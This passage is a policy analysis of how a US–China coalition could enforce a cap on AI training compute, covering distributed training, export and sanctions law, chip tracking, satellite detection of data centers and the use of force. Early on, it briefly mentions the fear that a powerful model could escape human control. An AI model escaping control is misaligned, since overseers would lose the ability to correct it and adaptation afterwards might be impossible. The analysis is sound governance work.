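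Ball was careful about how far distributed training would go. At the time, nobody knew whether developers could combine data centers with different owners or different types of chip. The Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B runs have since combined equipment from many owners, and Douillard and colleagues have mixed two generations of Google's chips. Ball's technical forecast has held up well, but only for models much smaller than those at the frontier.

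Ball also warned that strict controls could create something like the "War on Drugs" and drive AI development out of sight. He preferred to help society adapt to AI. Some people want a cap because they think a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control. Ball's approach would not satisfy them, since adapting after an escape might be impossible.

Others think governments can still keep track of the most important runs. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* took that view in March 2025 but cautioned that a shift to reinforcement learning could make tracking them harder. Kryś and colleagues agree that distributed training makes runs harder to detect and shut down. But spreading out the training doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so they expect export controls to remain useful and the largest companies to stay ahead.

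Spreading training over many sites is a much more serious problem if governments set a low cap. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest project of its kind and reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network that could train a model at that speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about five days but would need almost 16 months to reach 10^26. Real training would take longer because it is more demanding than Folding@home's work. Even so, volunteers or small companies could plausibly break the strict limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, while a cap of 10^26 would mostly concern organizations with large clusters.

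In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that distributed training will work with little loss of efficiency and that inspectors will have to check small data centers too. Even so, they conclude that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, though they could not do so today. Governments would have to install special monitoring equipment and build a shared facility that both sides trust to check sensitive information.

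Chips that securely count their own operations would be among the most useful tools, because inspectors could measure a run without first finding every site, but they could take even longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years to put enough of them into use, or at least five and a half years in all. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would by then take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which the home computers that trained Pluralis-8B could do in about four days.

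## How a coalition could close the outside routes

A coalition that wanted to stop prohibited training abroad could restrict the developers who might move there or put pressure on the countries that might host them. Restricting developers is simpler, because most companies capable of the largest training runs are already under the authority of the American or Chinese government.

### American law on relocation

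Redwood Research argues that a US president could stop a leading AI company from leaving the country without new powers from Congress. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and moving them abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them, so a developer would need permission to ship its own hardware. The president can also bring new items under the regulations.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) goes further and lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The government could use it to stop a company from moving money or intellectual property, including a model's parameters. A company that left its chips behind would still have to deal with foreign landlords, banks or cloud providers, so the act would probably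 apply to it too. People who violate either law can go to prison.

The same laws would bind every American bank, shipper and cloud provider that the company asked for help. A foreign bank that does business in the United States would also have reason to refuse. Smuggling would not supply enough chips, since smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand and a leading company would need millions.

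An administration can change export rules quickly. The Commerce Department issued its November 2026 rule on remote access as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act before considering public comments. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had already stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive.

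Exports of model parameters would be harder to restrict than exports of chips. IEEPA does not let the president restrict exports of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the government's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether model parameters qualify. The November rule also abolished the export category for model parameters, so the government would have to restore it or find another basis to stop a transfer.

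### What American law would miss

Redwood Research's argument is about a company that leaves the US permanently. Such a company would lose its American investors and bank accounts, and could struggle to buy chips anywhere, because the US government could threaten to cut off manufacturers that supplied it. These losses are serious for a business that plans to operate for decades, but matter less to a developer that wants to finish one training run, which might take two months from the halt order if it already rents a suitable hub.

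That developer would not have to export any hardware. It might only need to send a checkpoint across the border, and a backup copy could already be abroad. American law would then work mainly by punishment after the fact. Prosecutors could charge executives and engineers who stayed in the United States, and the government could give orders to an American company that owned the data center. The government would have less control over a foreign owner that accepted payment outside the American banking system, although it could threaten that owner's supply of new chips.

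Redwood Research also concedes that its measures probably would not stop individual researchers from emigrating with their own money, but it doubts that they could remember enough to compete with the companies they had left. That doubt seems right for a small group starting from nothing, but a group joining a foreign laboratory with a large cluster and a reasonably good model would have a better chance of competing.

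Fairly few people have the relevant expertise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget. They suggest interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work and paying some to do other things. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did something similar for former Soviet weapons scientists. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about a sixth of the price of a one-gigawatt data center.

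These powers work only if the government wants to use them. A president who favored the move could grant the export licenses and decline to prosecute. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would give the other parties limited help, because its Executive Council works by consensus. Either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to detect violations by the other and on its own threats to stop them.

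### China's draft controls and the ban on assistance

China may also restrict exports of its own AI technology. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalog. The draft would ban the export of 14 and let companies export the other 26 if they followed the rules, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense or central government functions.

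China's draft export controls could give officials a legal reason to stop a Chinese developer from sending a partly trained model abroad. For some transfers, officials would not have to wait for the final version, because advance registration has been required since the day the draft came out. The draft is unrelated to a training cap, and the commerce ministry presents it as routine management not directed at any particular country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports.

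China's draft controls on AI technologies would leave gaps. An ordinary commercial model might contain no sensitive national data, so the outright prohibition might not apply to it. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the draft also distinguishes between transferring a technology and giving customers access to a service, and leaves some digital services outside its rules for large models. Chinese researchers who took jobs abroad would carry much of their knowledge with them.

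Scher and colleagues' draft agreement bars parties from assisting banned AI research across borders, whether by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it, or by supplying chips for it. The ban is meant to cover the case where a company in one country employs someone in a second country to remotely operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop the part that took place on its territory. If the chips were in a country outside the agreement, the other two governments would still have to act against the company and the employee.

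This rule would help against the remote-access route, because it removes the excuse that the forbidden work happened elsewhere. But it covers only research that the agreement's technical body has classified as banned, such as work on more efficient training methods. The separate limits on training runs apply to entities within a party's jurisdiction, so the parties would need to specify that these include foreign subsidiaries.

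### Measures aimed at host countries

The coalition would have less authority over a host outside the agreement, but it could still influence that host in several ways. The times below are rough estimates, except where the draft agreement sets a deadline.

| Measure | What it needs | When it would take effect | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse chips and chipmaking tools | Help from the few countries that make them | Immediately for growth, many years for existing capacity | Chips already delivered |
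| Monitor rented chips | Access to data centers in member countries | Within months | Chips in non-parties |
| Offer members supervised access | Inspectors and a supply of chips | 120 days for the first declarations | Hosts that prefer to stay out or later withdraw |
| Bar non-parties from AI services | Orders to AI companies | Within days | Models that anyone can download |
| Impose sanctions | Banks and major trading partners | Months to years | A run that takes two months |
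| Disable hardware | Built-in switches, a cyberattack or military force | Hours to weeks | Checkpoints copied elsewhere |

### Refusing chips and chipmaking tools

Under the draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any non-party. They would also track other advanced chips sold to non-parties. Even among members, equipment would face tighter rules than chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for much longer. The Executive Council could also limit total chip production to keep any country from stockpiling chips before withdrawing.

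This policy could work because it depends on only a handful of companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips. Three firms, two of them South Korean, produce the fast memory the chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track new chips from the factory to a monitored site and, if that failed, halt production. But the United States and China would need help from the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which would have a seat on the Council at first.

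Refusing to supply chips would stop most of the planned growth, including the announced projects with room for about 30 million H100-equivalents. It would do little about the 2.9 million already there. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, it would take more than 15 years for the total to fall below 97,000, the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run within a month.

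Governments also need more information than export controls provide. Ansari points out that the controls alone do not show what a buyer does with its chips, whether someone has diverted them through a third country, or who is renting them.

### Chips already delivered

Koopmanschap and Barten divide hardware control into keeping monitored chips out of forbidden uses, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. That would be ten times the number needed for the month-long run, although the missing chips are unlikely to be in one place.

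Smaller data centers are harder to find. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. An automated system for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

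These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 10,000 would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days but take almost ten months to reach 10^26.

A hub in a country that has not joined the agreement may be easy to find, since it has no legal reason to hide, but the coalition would have no right to enter it. The coalition could try to buy the chips instead. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, all 2.9 million H100-equivalents outside the two powers would cost roughly $90 billion. A host that expected to be the last one open could ask for much more, and the data centers' ordinary customers would need to find computing elsewhere.

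The coalition could also attach conditions to new sales. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for checks that the US government could introduce in about a year. They sort these checks by whether they verify where chips are, who is using them or what the chips are computing. The distinction matters for a training cap because a chip that never leaves Abu Dhabi would pass every location check even while training a prohibited model.

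Congress is focusing on where exported chips end up. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers may add to this year's defense bill, would require a way to verify that the chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. The options include site inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

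The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that this is too slow and that the bill asks for "periodic" audits, when inspectors need to arrive at random or with little notice. A larger gap for a training cap is that the requirement would apply only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a cluster that stayed where it was would not need the new safeguards.

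### Supervised access and cloud services

Under the draft agreement, a host that joined could keep its data centers where they are, including large ones. Private companies would still own the chips, and members could normally expect approval to buy more chips. The technical body could permit training runs above the limit for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

This is a generous offer to a host whose customers mostly want to run existing models. A host that wanted the option of building its own frontier model as a hedge would give up more by accepting it. Inspectors could make their work easier by requiring slow connections between chips, which are enough for running many models but not for ordinary large-scale training. Distributed training methods would make that safeguard less reliable.

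Some members might accept the chips and then leave. The draft would require 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues also list stronger options. Members could install switches that let other governments disable their chips, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license. They could even put important data centers in third countries, where others could seize them if the owner's government withdrew. Foreign hubs would then discourage withdrawal, provided the host countries were trustworthy.

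Under the draft, countries outside the agreement could still rent chips in member countries, since inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. These non-parties could then use AI without building a hub. Scher and colleagues say members could go further and bar non-parties from renting chips or using AI models online. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only the one by Scher and colleagues included restrictions on cloud access for non-parties.

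A ban on AI services would hurt the excluded country quickly, because companies and public agencies that relied on foreign models could lose them overnight. But it would not interrupt a training run, and people could keep using models they had already downloaded. It would also give the country a strong reason to build its own models. It therefore seems better to allow supervised rental at first and keep the wider ban as a threat.

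### Sanctions and disabled hardware

The draft agreement would let members take what it calls protective actions against a country or company that seemed to be heading for superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or attack the data center.

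Sanctions would probably work best if the coalition threatened them before any training began. Once a run had started, the coalition might have less than two months to agree on sanctions, impose them and change the host's mind. Sanctions that came too late to stop a run could still deter the next one, or punish a company that hoped to sell the finished model.

Switching off chips remotely would be much faster, but the chips would need a mechanism for it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop one that a capable government could not easily defeat. They hope owners could then retrofit existing chips within one or two years, if authorities had kept track of those chips. But a country outside the agreement would have no reason to let anyone alter the chips it already had.

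The coalition could launch a cyberattack or an airstrike without the host's consent, and Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers showed how vulnerable these facilities are. But if the developer had saved a checkpoint in another country, it could resume training from it, and the coalition might have to find and stop the same project again.

### Selling chips only to states with certified rules

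*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a less drastic agreement that would also use chips as an incentive. Each country would regulate its own AI developers, and an international agency would help set standards and check whether countries met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. A country that failed could try again after improving its rules.

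Belfield thinks other governments would refuse to sell chips to a country that became a "compute haven", because the haven would undercut their companies and could endanger their security. The haven could not compete for long with an old stockpile, because AI chips become outdated so fast.

That argument is stronger for Belfield's agreement than for a cap. He assumes that countries in the agreement would keep building better models, so the haven would fall further behind each year. Under a cap or pause, those countries would stop advancing, so an old cluster would stay useful for longer. Belfield's agreement would also give developers less reason to leave, since they could continue large training runs at home if they followed the safety rules.

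The plan would probably begin with the United States and its allies, without China. Belfield would start from existing American export controls and add a register of chips, then random audits, and later security features on the chips. Participation would be easier to organize than in a global treaty because the main suppliers are all American allies. But the institutions might take years or decades to build, so they would help little if governments wanted a cap soon.

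Belfield expects smuggling and resentment from large buyers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In 2024 he judged diversion to be relatively small, which looks too optimistic now that Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. He acknowledges that countries might see the plan as unfair, as many see the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that controls already deny China advanced chips, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

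*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests building the conditions into the chips themselves, using tamper-resistant parts that inspectors could check wherever the chips went. The paper argues that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to many national ones, much as nearly 200 countries adopted common rules for civil aviation. It concedes that the main difficulty would be getting chip companies to take part before governments force them to.

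### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent for putting pressure on non-parties. Its members agreed to phase out CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. To stop production from moving abroad, they banned imports of CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990. Later they stopped exporting CFCs to non-parties and restricted imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the same rules.

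The threat was believable because carrying it out also helped the countries making it. Their companies were giving up CFCs and would otherwise have lost sales to foreign producers that were not. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

South Korea is the clearest example of how the trade rules worked. It had been expanding its CFC production, but its manufacturers depended on selling cars, refrigerators and electronics to countries in the agreement. It joined in 1992, by most accounts largely to protect those exports.

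Money also contributed to the treaty's success. In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, with a first three-year budget of $160 million and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Affordable substitutes were also becoming available, so nobody can say precisely how much of the success came from the threat of losing trade.

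The draft agreement's trade rules mainly cover what members sell. The Montreal Protocol also limited what its members bought, and an AI agreement could do the same. A ban on buying AI services from developers that had broken the cap would reduce the profit from a prohibited training run, especially if the members included the largest markets. It would have no effect on a government that wanted the model for its own use.

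Such a ban would be hard to enforce against a hidden run. The Montreal Protocol's members considered restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. AI models pose the same problem, because a customer cannot tell from a model's answers how many FLOP were used to train it.

The Montreal Protocol also had trouble with cheating. Smugglers sold large amounts of CFCs in the 1990s, after rich countries had cut production. Emissions of one type, CFC-11, began rising again around 2012, and scientists later traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, although China was a member. Emissions fell after the discovery. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of illegal production, but an AI agreement might not have that much time to find a prohibited training run.

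### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

All controls on chips weaken if developers learn to do more with fewer chips. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents a developer would need to match, within 30 days, the ability that a 10^26 FLOP run gives today. It compares the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite with a slower rate chosen for illustration.

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | 1.5-fold improvement a year |
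|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97,000 | 97,000 |
| 1 | 32,000 | 65,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 43,000 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 29,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 19,000 |

At the faster rate, the necessary cluster would fall below 10,000 H100s, the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, in just over two years. At the slower rate, it would take about five and a half years. A sudden advance could shorten either period. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven.

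Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on better algorithms. They would also let the head of the technical body change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, though the Executive Council would have to approve the change within 30 days. The research restrictions could slow progress considerably if most of the important researchers lived in member countries. Researchers elsewhere could continue, and anyone could use what they published.

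Existing AI models could also find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much, and warned that monitoring would become harder if this changed. Models have improved a great deal since then. A hub could therefore help weaken the cap by using existing models for this research, without doing anything that looked like a large training run.

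Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on new chips to hold up better than searches for old ones. Each new chip still has to come from one of a few factories, even if the limit is lowered to cover smaller clusters. This is a good reason to start tracking new chips early, even without an agreement on training. But tracking new chips would not fix a policy that depends on finding every small cluster already in use.

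### Rules written by two governments

Countries outside the United States and China would have good reasons to object to the draft agreement. The American and Chinese governments would choose the head of the technical body and could amend the agreement without anyone else's vote, while other members could only make recommendations. Even a mid-sized training run in France or India would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.

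Non-parties could also object that, under international law, a treaty normally cannot impose duties on a country that has not agreed to it. The draft would nevertheless deny them advanced chips and declare that members could use force against them in some circumstances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats countries unequally, but it lets non-nuclear members enrich uranium under inspection and does not give two governments control over its amendments.

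Scher and colleagues expect the Council to expand, and accept that powerful countries will join only if the agreement suits their interests. But if every member had a veto, adding members would make decisions harder. If each member independently had a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, two members would approve it 81% of the time and seven only 48%. The Council could avoid much of this by using majority votes for technical questions and keeping vetoes for amendments.

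Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognize it as a state. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which could also suit other governments willing to follow the rules but not to join.

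Some countries might build frontier AI together instead. Belfield has proposed a joint project for the United States and its allies, and the allies could try something similar on their own if a cap restricted the United States. The countries other than the United States and China include those where ASML, TSMC and the main memory makers are based, so they could threaten the coalition's chip supply as well as depend on it.

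Countries attempting a joint project would still face obstacles. Their chips are spread over many owners, American companies control a large share of them, and most advanced chips rely on American designs or software. The project would also be conspicuous and slow to organize. These countries seem more likely to attempt it in response to an agreement that shut them out than to profit from one that gave them a say. Offering the chipmaking countries seats at the start would reduce the risk, and the coalition would need their help with export controls anyway.

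### The risk of conflict

Scher and colleagues argue that the threat of force should be explicit, because a government is less likely to start a dangerous project if it knows what will follow. In their draft, force is only a last resort. A country that used it would have to explain publicly what it was targeting, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. It could not take territory or try to overthrow the government.

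Other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a target country outside the agreement would have made no such promise, and neither would its allies. Many of the places best able to host a large run are also dangerous to attack. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, while Japan and much of Europe have defense treaties with the United States. A threat to bomb a data center near Paris would be hard to believe, so force might deter only weaker hosts.

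Mistakes would be likely because a campus training a prohibited model can look the same as one serving customers. Members of the draft agreement would have five days to answer a concern, and 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site once the Council had approved an inspection. If the host country was not a member, the coalition might have to either wait for proof while the run continued or attack on weak evidence. A government that feared such an attack might move its chips underground or scatter them, which would make later inspections harder. Emirati officials are already considering such measures because of Iran.

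The danger also depends on how much people fear the model. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction might see even a serious regional conflict as the smaller risk, but a government that thought extinction unlikely would see an attack on a civilian data center as ordinary aggression. It could see the attack that way even if the training run had broken the cap, especially if the run was only slightly above 10^24 FLOP. The coalition could reserve force for runs far above the limit, but it would then need another way to stop smaller violations.
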